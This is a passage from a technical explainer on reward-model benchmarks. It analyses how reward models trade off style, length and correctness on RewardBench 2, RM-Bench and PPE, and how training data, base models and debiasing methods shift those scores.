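| GPQA | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| MBPP-Plus | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| IFEval | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
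| Mean of the five | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The length baseline, which always favours the longer answer, beat chance on Chatbot Arena's votes but scores below chance here. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B agreed with only 59.1% of the votes, slightly fewer than the baseline, but its mean of 0.64 on correctness is the second highest of any reward model tested.

Length does matter on MBPP-Plus, though. The baseline scored 0.31 there, which means the longer program was usually the wrong one. A rule that always favoured the shorter answer would score about 0.69, slightly above Athene-RM-70B, without any check of the code. A good MBPP-Plus score can therefore reflect a bias toward shorter answers.

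The low GPQA scores also need careful interpretation. The questions have four options, so guessing is right about a quarter of the time, well above the 10% cut-off. Some answers will therefore be marked right for the correct letter even though their reasoning is as poor as that of answers marked wrong. A reward model that can't identify the right option has no good basis for preferring the lucky guess.

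### Knowing, checking and obeying

These categories test at least three abilities. A reward model can reject the 90-minute innings only if the relevant fact is already stored in its weights, because nothing in the question or the answer reveals the error. It can in principle reject a faulty derivation by working through the written steps. It can reject an answer that breaks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u", just by comparing the answer with the request.

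*FormalRewardBench* (2026) contains an unusually pure example of a derivation, because no outside fact is at issue. Its items are proofs written for a computer proof checker, some with planted errors. One correct proof combines "a is less than b" and "b is less than c" to conclude that a is less than c. The faulty version gives the same two premises in the wrong order, and the checker rejects it.

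RewardBench 2 has a separate category for each ability. In its 183 Math items, the team checked every label by hand. In its 160 Precise Instruction Following items, a program checks the constraint, and all four answers come from the same model so that their general quality is similar. Scores on the three categories can come apart widely:

| Model | Factuality | Math | Precise Instruction Following |
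|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (judge) | 87.2% | 72.7% | 54.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 77.6% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 82.7% | 74.9% | 41.9% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 75.5% | 89.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 67.4% | 85.2% | 57.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash beats LMUnit by more than 12 points on Math but trails it by almost 20 on Factuality. Checking whether an answer obeys a constraint requires the least knowledge, yet every model in the table scores lowest on it. A reward model may give little weight to a single stray letter in an otherwise good answer.

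Judges can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which should help most with derivations. Huang and colleagues report that judges reach over 90% on mathematical reasoning while most ordinary reward models stay around 70%, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 90% in their results. The next-best judge in their main table scored 80.1%, barely ahead of the best ordinary reward model at 78.7%.

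"Factuality" covers more than one ability. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which evaluates language models rather than reward models, has separate tests for recalling memorised facts, finding facts by searching, staying faithful to a supplied document and answering questions about images. RewardBench 2 Factuality and RM-Bench's chat category are closest to the test of memorised facts. In *RecRM-Bench* (2026), which concerns recommendation systems, a reward model mainly has to detect where an answer contradicts the output of the tools the system used. A reward model could do this well with little knowledge of the subject, because the tool output supplies the evidence.

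A reward for accuracy also does not measure relevance unless its designers add that separately. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a training reward based on how many of an answer's claims the evidence supports. The reward rose as answers included more true claims that did not address the question. For every method that produced long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained such claims.

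## How style can outweigh correctness in a reward

In RM-Bench's example about Schrödinger's cat, the true explanation received a reward of 4.48 and a false one received 4.47. Liu and colleagues also scored a longer false explanation, which repeats the error and adds that the thought experiment highlights the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. It received 4.66, the highest reward of the three. The extra clause raised the reward by 0.19, compared with only 0.01 for getting the physics right.

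A reward model that favors style over correctness scores well when the better answer is also longer or better formatted, which is common when a test pairs a strong assistant's answer with a weak one's. It scores poorly when the more polished answer contains the error. RM-Bench measures this bias by varying style separately from correctness.

### Nine comparisons per prompt

Each chosen and each rejected answer in RM-Bench comes in three styles. The starting version is detailed and uses Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to strip the markup from this version, and then to summarise the plain text as a short answer. Three versions of the chosen answer and three of the rejected one give nine comparisons:

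| | Rejected: short | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy are each an average over three comparisons. The correct answer has the richer style in the Easy comparisons, the styles match in the Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the Hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three measures.

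Style differs most in the chat category, where a Hard comparison can pair a correct answer of about 40 tokens with a wrong one of about 490. In code, the short answers average about 500 tokens and the longest about 660.

In 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B led the RM-Bench ranking with an overall score of 70.1%, but it scored below chance on Hard:

| Reward model | Year of result | Easy | Normal | Hard |
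|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 2025 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

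The safety items raise the 46.6% average because one answer refuses and the other complies, a difference that is easy to detect in any style. On Hard comparisons in the other categories, the 2024 Skywork model scored 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, all below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The same breakdown largely explains why FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, almost perfect on RewardBench Chat, did so much worse on RM-Bench's chat category, where it scored 93.3% on Easy, 72.1% on Normal and 18.6% on Hard. It often chose the true answer when the two answers looked alike, but when the false one was longer or better formatted, it chose that one more than four times in five.

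By contrast, SOLAR-10.7B, a chat assistant trained with DPO, is more accurate when the wrong answer has the richer style. Its chat average of 78.6% was the highest among the 20 best models, because its chat accuracy stayed between 73% and 83% at every difficulty level. But it scored close to chance in mathematics and code, so a weak preference for rich style does not by itself make a good reward model.

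Scores have since risen a great deal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs filtered by people and language models. The best, an experimental version with extra training pairs, reached 93.5% on Hard. The smallest, trained on the same 26 million pairs, reached only 54.8%, and two older 70-billion-parameter models scored 47.8% and 54.0% in the Skywork team's tests. The top scores may be somewhat inflated, since Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with unusually many wrong benchmark labels. Reward models that write out reasoning before they judge fall in between. The Skywork team lists an overall RM-Bench score of 83.9% for a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, and *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) lists 76.6% for a 7-billion-parameter version.

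### A toy model of the trade-off

A simple model shows how style and correctness can trade off. Suppose that a reward is the sum of a bonus for being correct, a bonus for rich style, and noise. The gap between the chosen and the rejected answer is then

reward gap = a + b × k + noise

Here a is the value of being right and b the value of having the richer style. The number k is 1 in an Easy comparison, 0 in a Normal one and −1 in a Hard one. If the noise follows a normal distribution, and a and b are measured in units of its standard deviation, then

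accuracy = Φ(a + b × k)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Running Φ backwards turns each accuracy into a number of standard deviations. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracies of 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6% become about 1.23, 0.67 and −0.09.

The Normal figure gives a = 0.67. The style term changes from −b on Hard to +b on Easy, so b is half the difference between those two figures, or about 0.66. Under these assumptions, a richer style raised the reward roughly as much as being correct did. On Hard comparisons the two effects cancelled out, which left accuracy near 50%.

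This calculation is an illustration and does not measure anything inside the reward model. It also doesn't quite fit the three figures, because it implies that the Easy and Hard values should average 0.67, but they average 0.57. The gap may arise because style counts for more on some items than on others, which would add noise whenever the styles differ. The calculation also treats removing some bold text as equal to cutting 400 tokens.

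Applied to each category separately, it gives quite different values for the same reward model:

| Category | Value of being right (a) | Value of richer style (b) | Ratio b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.84 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics | 0.41 | 0.86 | 2.1 |
| Code | 0.17 | 0.60 | 3.5 |

Style affected the reward least in code, but it outweighed correctness by the most there because the model barely distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones. A low Hard score can therefore result from a strong response to style, weak error detection, or both, and Normal accuracy helps show which.

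In the extreme case, a reward model gives correctness no weight (a = 0). With b = 0.66, it would score about 75% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 25% on Hard. It would look competent on a chat test where the good answers are also more polished, but score at chance on a factual test where the wrong answers are as polished as the right ones.

Under the toy model, most of the recent improvement on Hard would come from telling right from wrong more reliably. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a is about 1.65 and b about 0.39. Raising a to 1.65 while leaving b at 0.66 would bring Hard accuracy to 84%, whereas lowering b to 0.39 while leaving a at 0.67 would bring it only to 61%. A reward model can therefore score high on Hard and still prefer rich style.

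### Style bias when neither answer is wrong

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how reward models and people respond to style, without inserting errors into the answers. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. A second rewrite produced the plain version, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten. They used 100 questions per feature, and three people judged each pair. The four reward models they tested were all trained on the same Skywork preference data.

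These models preferred the list-formatted answer in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. Averaged over the five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for lists, because people preferred lists about as often as the models did.

The training data contained milder versions of some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a given feature, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time for list formatting and 54.4% of the time for jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. A reward model can apparently learn a strong preference from a weak one in its training labels.

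Style may outweigh correctness because reward models can represent length more easily than truth. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to read properties of an answer from the internal activity of frozen reward models. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the classifier identified verbose answers with 79.5% accuracy and correct ones with 69.8%. But the classifiers for five of the models scored 82.1% or 82.2% on verbosity, which could happen if each one always gave the more common label. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence for this explanation.

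### Newer models can penalise length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested length and correctness together on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then took one right and one wrong solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the right solution to about 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length should prefer the right solution to the wrong one equally often, whether the right one is short or expanded.

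| Reward model | Right solution, normal length | Right solution, expanded | Expanded, after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older model has the best score with expanded solutions, 83.7%, although it can't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones at equal length. The newer models instead score up to 25 points lower when the right solution is longer. Fein and colleagues suggest that the newer models' developers overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the preference for length. Some of the lower rewards might also be justified, if the 8-billion-parameter model made mistakes while expanding its solutions.

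A confident tone can also outweigh correctness, and RM-Bench doesn't vary it. When the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers, accuracy against flatly stated wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 points. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked the hedged correct answer above the confident wrong one in only 26.5% of the GSM8K multiple-choice questions. The same model scored 86.5% on RM-Bench Hard, so its resistance to length and formatting did not extend to confident wording.

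### Removing the bias

One way to reduce a bias is to change the reward model's internal activity as it scores an answer. Fein and colleagues averaged this activity over expanded solutions and over the originals, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. With p as that direction, scaled to length one, and h as the activity for a new answer, the correction is

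h_new = h − (p · h) p

which removes whatever part of h points along p. The last column of the table above shows the effect. For the three newer models, most or some of the lost accuracy came back, and the older model fell to near chance once it could no longer use length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed only from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar correction for hedging almost eliminated the penalty for uncertainty. It did not work for sycophancy: the team could not stop reward models from favouring agreement with users' wrong suggestions without other costs, such as less agreement with right ones.

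Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond to formatting in reward models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They compared 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, and switched off the ten features that responded to Markdown most strongly and consistently. This raised Hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models, without retraining. Most of the candidate features were in the models' second to fourth layers (numbered from zero), which suggests that the models detect formatting as a surface property before they process much of the meaning.

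It's also possible to change the influence of each training example. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, began with a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and an earlier Skywork collection of 74,508 usable pairs. They estimated how giving each pair more weight would affect the model's loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. From these estimates they calculated weights meant to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and trained the model again. A second version set separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety item, which makes fifteen targets instead of three. The changes, in percentage points, compare with the best result from the main SteerRM experiment as follows:

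| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM, on Tulu-3-8B-RM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 | not reported |
| Patterning, three targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Patterning, fifteen targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |

In each case Easy falls, Hard rises and Normal barely moves, as the toy model predicts when b shrinks and a stays the same. The patterning gains would probably be smaller on an independent test, because the team used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to measure the final results. RewardBench 2 is only a partial check, since the team consulted it when choosing settings. The method also takes a lot of computing, with about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips needed to estimate the effects of the training pairs.

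Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in the RewardBench average. The improvement was large for vagueness and jargon but only 3.4 points for length. For lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The reward models had liked lists about as much as people did, so training them to like lists less moved them away from human judgement. (With 100 judged pairs per feature, a change of five points is within the range of chance.)

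Scoring correctness separately from verbosity does not always fix the problem. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward does this, but when Liu and colleagues plotted its correctness scores, those for right and wrong answers separated clearly only on safety items. They overlapped heavily in mathematics and code, as one would expect if the model had trouble detecting the errors.

### Style as part of quality

One objection to all of these methods is that some style is part of an answer's quality. People preferred the list-formatted answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, and a numbered list is easier to follow when the steps matter. The short chat answers in RM-Bench are about a tenth as long as the detailed ones, so they leave out information as well as decoration. A reader might reasonably prefer 400 useful words with one small mistake to 30 words with none. Some of the errors on Hard comparisons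 are therefore more defensible than they appear from the score.

The patterning experiment shows that correcting a reward model's preference for length can also make it favor wrong refusals. RM-Bench includes harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal, which is often shorter. With three targets, Easy accuracy on these items fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, and even Normal accuracy fell by 16.8 points. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. The method had reduced the weight of these pairs because they rewarded length, but they also taught the model not to refuse harmless requests. Restoring their normal weight reduced the drop in Easy accuracy from 44.1 points to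 13.3 and preserved the gain on Hard.

Fein and colleagues propose that verbosity alone should not lead a reward model to prefer an incorrect answer, which is a more limited goal than indifference to length. In the toy model, b can then be above zero as long as a is comfortably larger, so that style can decide between two correct answers but can't make a false answer score higher than a correct one.

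Whether debiasing costs chat accuracy depends on how the chat test pairs its answers. The patterning results for RM-Bench's chat category are the most detailed evidence:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before patterning | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% | 64.5% |
| Three targets | 65.5% | 74.3% | 65.9% | 68.6% |
| Fifteen targets | 88.5% | 77.7% | 42.0% | 69.4% |

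Accuracy did not fall when both answers had the same style, and the chat average rose by four to five points. On Easy comparisons, however, the three-target version lost 25 points. A debiased model could likewise score lower on RewardBench Chat, or on any chat test where the better answer is usually the fuller one, even if it had become better at spotting errors.

Human votes are a harder case because voters themselves often favour longer answers. Still, resistance to style and agreement with voters can improve together. From the smallest to the largest Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3, Hard accuracy rose from 54.8% to 70.1%, and accuracy on PPE's human votes rose from 65.3% to 70.6%. These models differ in size and not in any debiasing step, so the comparison doesn't show how reducing a single model's style bias would affect its agreement with voters.

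## How training data and base models move the two scores apart

Published reward models usually differ in size, base model (the language model that training starts from) and training data, so a ranking can't show why one model does better on Focus and another on Factuality. Malik and colleagues separated these causes by training about 120 reward models themselves, all with the Bradley-Terry loss and the same software. They varied the base model, the preference data, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of epochs (passes through the data).

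Most runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Others started from later versions of that model, taken after DPO or after reinforcement learning, or from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Five runs used models with 70 billion parameters.

### The two collections of preference data

The Tulu mix has about 270,000 pairs. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), several models, sometimes including Tulu's own SFT model, answered each prompt. GPT-4o then rated four answers per prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) puts the cost of these ratings at about $10,000.

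The Skywork mix is smaller and more varied. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, started with about 378,000 pairs from public datasets and kept 81,973:

| Source | Pairs | What makes the chosen answer better |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | ArmoRM, another reward model, gave it the highest score of five answers and the rejected one the lowest |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | The rejected answer reads well but has a deliberate flaw |
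| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People rated it more helpful |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | It refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one |

Half of the Magpie pairs are mathematics problems, and only 13% are requests for information.

### Opposite strengths on every base model

With Tulu 3 8B SFT as the base, the Tulu mix produced a reward model that scored 74.3% on Factuality and 71.3% on Focus. The Skywork mix produced one that scored 62.9% and 93.7%. Both runs used the same learning rate and two epochs, so the data explain the difference, apart from chance and the extra training steps that a larger collection brings. The other base models of similar size show the same pattern:

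| Base model | Factuality: Tulu mix | Factuality: Skywork mix | Factuality: both | Focus: Tulu mix | Focus: Skywork mix | Focus: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 74.3% | 62.9% | 73.3% | 71.3% | 93.7% | 88.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 72.6% | 63.2% | 75.2% | 72.3% | 89.3% | 85.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 72.4% | 60.2% | 76.4% | 72.5% | 86.3% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1% | 60.6% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 83.4% | 81.4% |
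| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.4% | 62.5% | 74.3% | 76.2% | 92.3% | 90.7% |

On Factuality, the lowest-scoring Tulu-mix model in the table beats the highest-scoring Skywork-mix model by almost six points. On Focus, the lowest-scoring Skywork-mix model beats the highest-scoring Tulu-mix model by about seven. The Skywork mix also gives a higher six-category average on all five bases, by 0.8 to 4.0 points, although that result depends on how the benchmark weights its categories.

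The Skywork mix's advantage in chat does not hold on every benchmark. Malik and colleagues also ran some of these reward models on older benchmarks. Among models trained from Tulu 3 8B SFT for one epoch at the same learning rate, the Skywork-mix model scored 87.1% on RewardBench, while two Tulu-mix models scored 78.8% and 78.7%. On PPE's human votes the order reversed, with 61.0% for the Skywork-mix model and 63.5% and 63.4% for the Tulu-mix models. On PPE's correctness set, the Skywork-mix model scored 59.5%, between the Tulu-mix models' 60.8% and 58.8%.

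Training on votes moves scores on the two kinds of chat test further apart. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares reward models trained on existing public datasets. The model trained on about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes scored 69.4% on PPE's human votes but 52.2% on RewardBench 2, while the model trained on the Tulu mix scored 63.9% and 64.8%. The vote-trained model had an advantage on PPE because PPE's votes also come from Chatbot Arena visitors.

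### A trade-off or a gap in coverage

The results of training on both collections favour the explanation that each collection lacks examples of something a reward model needs to learn to check for. They give less support to a trade-off in which a model that learns to value relevance must give less weight to accuracy. On three of the five base models, training on both collections gave a higher Factuality score than either collection alone. On the other two, the score was within about one point of the Tulu mix's. Focus fell by 1.5 to 4.8 points compared with the Skywork mix but stayed well above the Tulu mix.

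A rough calculation for Tulu 3 8B SFT shows how far this is from a simple compromise. The Tulu mix supplies about 77% of the combined pairs. If each score were an average of the two separate results, weighted by the number of pairs, then

expected Factuality = 0.77 × 74.3 + 0.23 × 62.9 = 71.7

expected Focus = 0.77 × 71.3 + 0.23 × 93.7 = 76.5

The actual scores were 73.3 and 88.9. Focus was about 12 points higher than calculated, even though Tulu pairs outnumbered Skywork pairs by more than three to one.

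The missing examples are probably pairs in which one answer is off topic. In the Tulu mix, every answer attempts the user's prompt, so relevance seldom determines which answer is chosen. The OffsetBias part of the Skywork mix has 3,062 pairs that directly train a model to prefer relevant answers. Park, Jwa and colleagues built them for *OffsetBias* (2024) with the LLMBar method, in which the rejected answer responds to an altered request. Malik and colleagues later used the same method for Focus. GPT-4 wrote the rejected answers in OffsetBias, while the chosen ones often came from a weaker model.

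A small number of such pairs can have a large effect. Park and colleagues trained a judge on OffsetBias plus 268,000 other preference examples, then repeated the training without the off-topic pairs, which made up about 1% of the data. Accuracy on LLMBar dropped from 81.4% to 67.2%, while accuracy on two other tests changed by less than half a point.

The same happened with ordinary reward models. When Park and colleagues added OffsetBias to FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the model's score on RewardBench Chat Hard, which is mostly LLMBar pairs, rose by almost 16 points to 80.7%, and its Chat score fell by about two points. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.3% on Chat Hard when Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained it on a 700,000-pair collection without OffsetBias, and 84.5% when they trained it on their own unfiltered pool, which includes OffsetBias. Their data shared some prompts with RewardBench, but removing most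 of the overlap from the final 80,000-pair mix changed the Chat Hard score by no more than 1.5 points.

These results make off-topic pairs the most likely source of the Focus advantage, but they don't prove it. The direct test would be to remove the 3,062 pairs from the Skywork mix, retrain, and measure Focus.

Coverage is a less certain explanation for Factuality. The Skywork mix has some pairs with planted factual errors, since a wrong fact is one of five kinds of flaw in the rest of OffsetBias, but they are a small part of the collection. The Tulu mix has truthfulness ratings throughout, but the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o produced those ratings and labelled the answers in RewardBench 2 Factuality. Some of the Tulu mix's advantage could come from learning GPT-4o's judgments of accuracy, including any mistakes that remained after Claude's check. The lack of a clear difference on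 PPE's correctness set, which has no such judge, doesn't show whether this happened, because that set mostly tests mathematics, code and exam questions.

Having many training examples on a subject isn't enough to raise the score on it either. Mathematics makes up more than a third of the Skywork mix, yet the Skywork-mix models scored higher than the Tulu-mix models on RewardBench 2 Math for only two of the five base models. A possible reason is that the labels on the math pairs came from ArmoRM's scores rather than from checking the solutions.

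### Training length, and a table with the wrong headings

Malik and colleagues report the effect of training length in an appendix table, but three of its column headings are wrong. The column headed "Chat" contains Factuality scores, "Factuality" contains precise instruction following, and "IF" (for instruction following) contains Focus. The error can be seen by comparing the scores of a model that appears in both this table and the main results, the best Tulu-mix model on Tulu 3 8B SFT. In the main results, it scores 74.3% on Factuality, 35.6% on instruction following and 71.3% on Focus. The appendix lists the same three numbers under "Chat", "Factuality" and "IF". A reader who trusts the headings would think this model gets barely a third of the factual items right. The error is in both the original paper and its later revision.

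With the headings corrected, the results at the middle learning rate are as follows:

| Base model and data | Epochs | Factuality | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu mix | 1 | 70.3% | 59.8% |
| | 2 | 74.3% | 71.3% |
| | 3 | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork mix | 1 | 62.9% | 82.6% |
| | 2 | 62.9% | 93.7% |
| | 3 | 65.9% | 88.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Tulu mix | 1 | 73.3% | 63.2% |
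| | 2 | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| | 3 | 66.7% | 74.5% |

A second epoch raised Focus by 11 to 13 points in all three cases, but its effect on Factuality ranged from a four-point gain to a four-point loss. On Tulu 3 8B SFT, the Skywork mix's lead on Focus stayed between 19 and 23 points however long training lasted. The Tulu mix's lead on Factuality was 11.4 points after two epochs but only 1.9 after three. The Focus difference is thus much more robust than the Factuality difference, though with only a single run, some of this variation may be chance.

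The choice of run also affects the comparison between base models. Qwen has the smallest differences in the main results, but those come from the run with the best average, which trained for two epochs. After one epoch, Qwen with the Tulu mix scored four points higher on Factuality and 13 points lower on Focus. Reporting that run would have made the contrast with the Skywork mix look about as large as on the other base models.

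### Larger models and different starting points

Size also moved the scores apart. All three available comparisons between 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models show higher Factuality and lower Focus for the larger model:

| Base model and data | Factuality: 8B | Factuality: 70B | Focus: 8B | Focus: 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 SFT, Tulu mix | 74.3% | 79.6% | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| Tulu 3 SFT, both mixes | 73.3% | 80.8% | 88.9% | 77.8% |
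| Llama 3.1 Instruct, both mixes | 74.3% | 81.3% | 90.7% | 86.5% |

Larger language models usually retain more facts, which would account for the Factuality gain. The drop in Focus is harder to explain and may have little to do with size. The team tried few settings on the 70-billion-parameter models, because each took about 1,280 GPU hours, and at the smaller size, one extra epoch changed Focus by as much as these drops. A larger model can also score higher on both. Among later Skywork models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B scored 76.2% on Factuality and 96.0% on Focus, and the 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama 3.1 scored 8.4 and 2.4 points higher.

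Among the five smaller bases, Factuality depended less on the choice of base than on the choice of data. With both mixes, their Factuality scores differed by at most 3.1 points and their Focus scores by at most 9.3. Switching between the Tulu and Skywork mixes on the same base changed Factuality by 8.5 to 12.9 points. On Math, however, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct reached 71.6% with both mixes, ahead of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct at 69.9%, which fits Qwen's own strength in the subject.

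The base model's earlier training matters too. With both mixes, reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.0% on Factuality and 83.2% on Focus when they started from the raw pretrained model, and 74.3% and 90.7% when they started from the Instruct version. Within the Tulu family, Factuality rose from 73.3% to 76.4% between the SFT and RL versions, while Focus fell from 88.9% to 84.8%. This is weak evidence that the later versions' training on Tulu preference data produced the same split, because with the Tulu mix alone the changes were small and in the opposite direction.

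### A preference for familiar answers

A reward model also inherits a slight preference for its base model's writing. Malik and colleagues collected answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and compared how reward models ranked them. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than those built on Llama or Qwen did, and the Llama and Qwen groups likewise favoured answers from their own families. Because every group ranked the same answers, differences in quality between the eight models can't explain this. The preference remained when the team separated the reward models by training data. Training data also had an effect, since reward models trained on the Tulu mix ranked Tulu's answers higher than those trained on the Skywork mix did.

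This preference can change a category score when different models wrote the chosen and rejected answers. For example, a reward model built on Qwen scores higher if Qwen wrote the accurate answer and lower if Qwen wrote an inaccurate one. RewardBench 2 limits this effect by using two models each from the Llama, Qwen and Tulu families, along with models from other developers, for both Factuality and Focus. PPE's correctness pairs avoid it because the same model wrote both answers. Reward models may also inherit more than a preference for their base model's writing. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports inherited value biases in leading open reward models built on Llama and Gemma.

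### Reasoning before scoring

Reward models that write out their reasoning before a verdict show the same split, and it is sometimes extreme. *Beyond Length Scaling* lists the Instruct version of RM-R1-7B at 85.3% on Focus and 42.6% on Factuality. JudgeLRM-7B scores higher on Factuality, at 53.8%, than on Focus, at 46.8%. These models compare two answers at a time, so their scores are best compared with one another, not with those of ordinary reward models.

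The paper also tested whether the kind of reasoning matters, using versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. "Breadth" reasoning judges the answers by many criteria, such as clarity and tone. "Depth" reasoning first works out its own solution and then judges the answers against it. A mixed version learned breadth for matters of preference and depth for matters of correctness. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, the versions scored as follows:

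| Kind of reasoning | PPE's MATH set | RewardBench 2 Factuality | RewardBench 2 Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 84.1% | 62.0% | 86.7% |
| Breadth | 75.2% | 55.7% | 88.9% |
| Depth | 86.5% | 61.8% | 89.3% |
| Mixed | 86.7% | 65.8% | 91.3% |

Depth reasoning beat breadth by 11 points on mathematics but did no better than unstructured reasoning on Factuality, which depends more on stored facts.

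Training improved both abilities here too. Reinforcement learning on about 21,000 pairs raised the unstructured version's scores from 46.0% to 62.0% on Factuality and from 76.6% to 86.7% on Focus. The training data included OffsetBias pairs, which probably helped with Focus.

Reasoning seems to help only when the reward model is fairly large. *Think Twice* (2025) compared reward models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, and found that those that reason outperformed the other kinds only above 14 billion parameters. JudgeLRM-7B averaged 64.3%, behind even the weaker reward models that output a number directly.

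## When a gap between two category scores means something

A reward model can score 90% in one category and 75% in another without being weaker in the second. The 90% might come from pairs of answers, where guessing scores 50%, and the 75% from items with four answers, where guessing scores 25%. The lower-scoring category might also have few items, noisy labels, or questions that are hard for every reward model. A reader can check most of this with arithmetic on published scores.

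### Different chance levels

Suppose a reward model recognises the better answer on a share k of the items and guesses on the rest, where a guess is right with probability c. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × c

and solving for k gives the usual correction for chance:

k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

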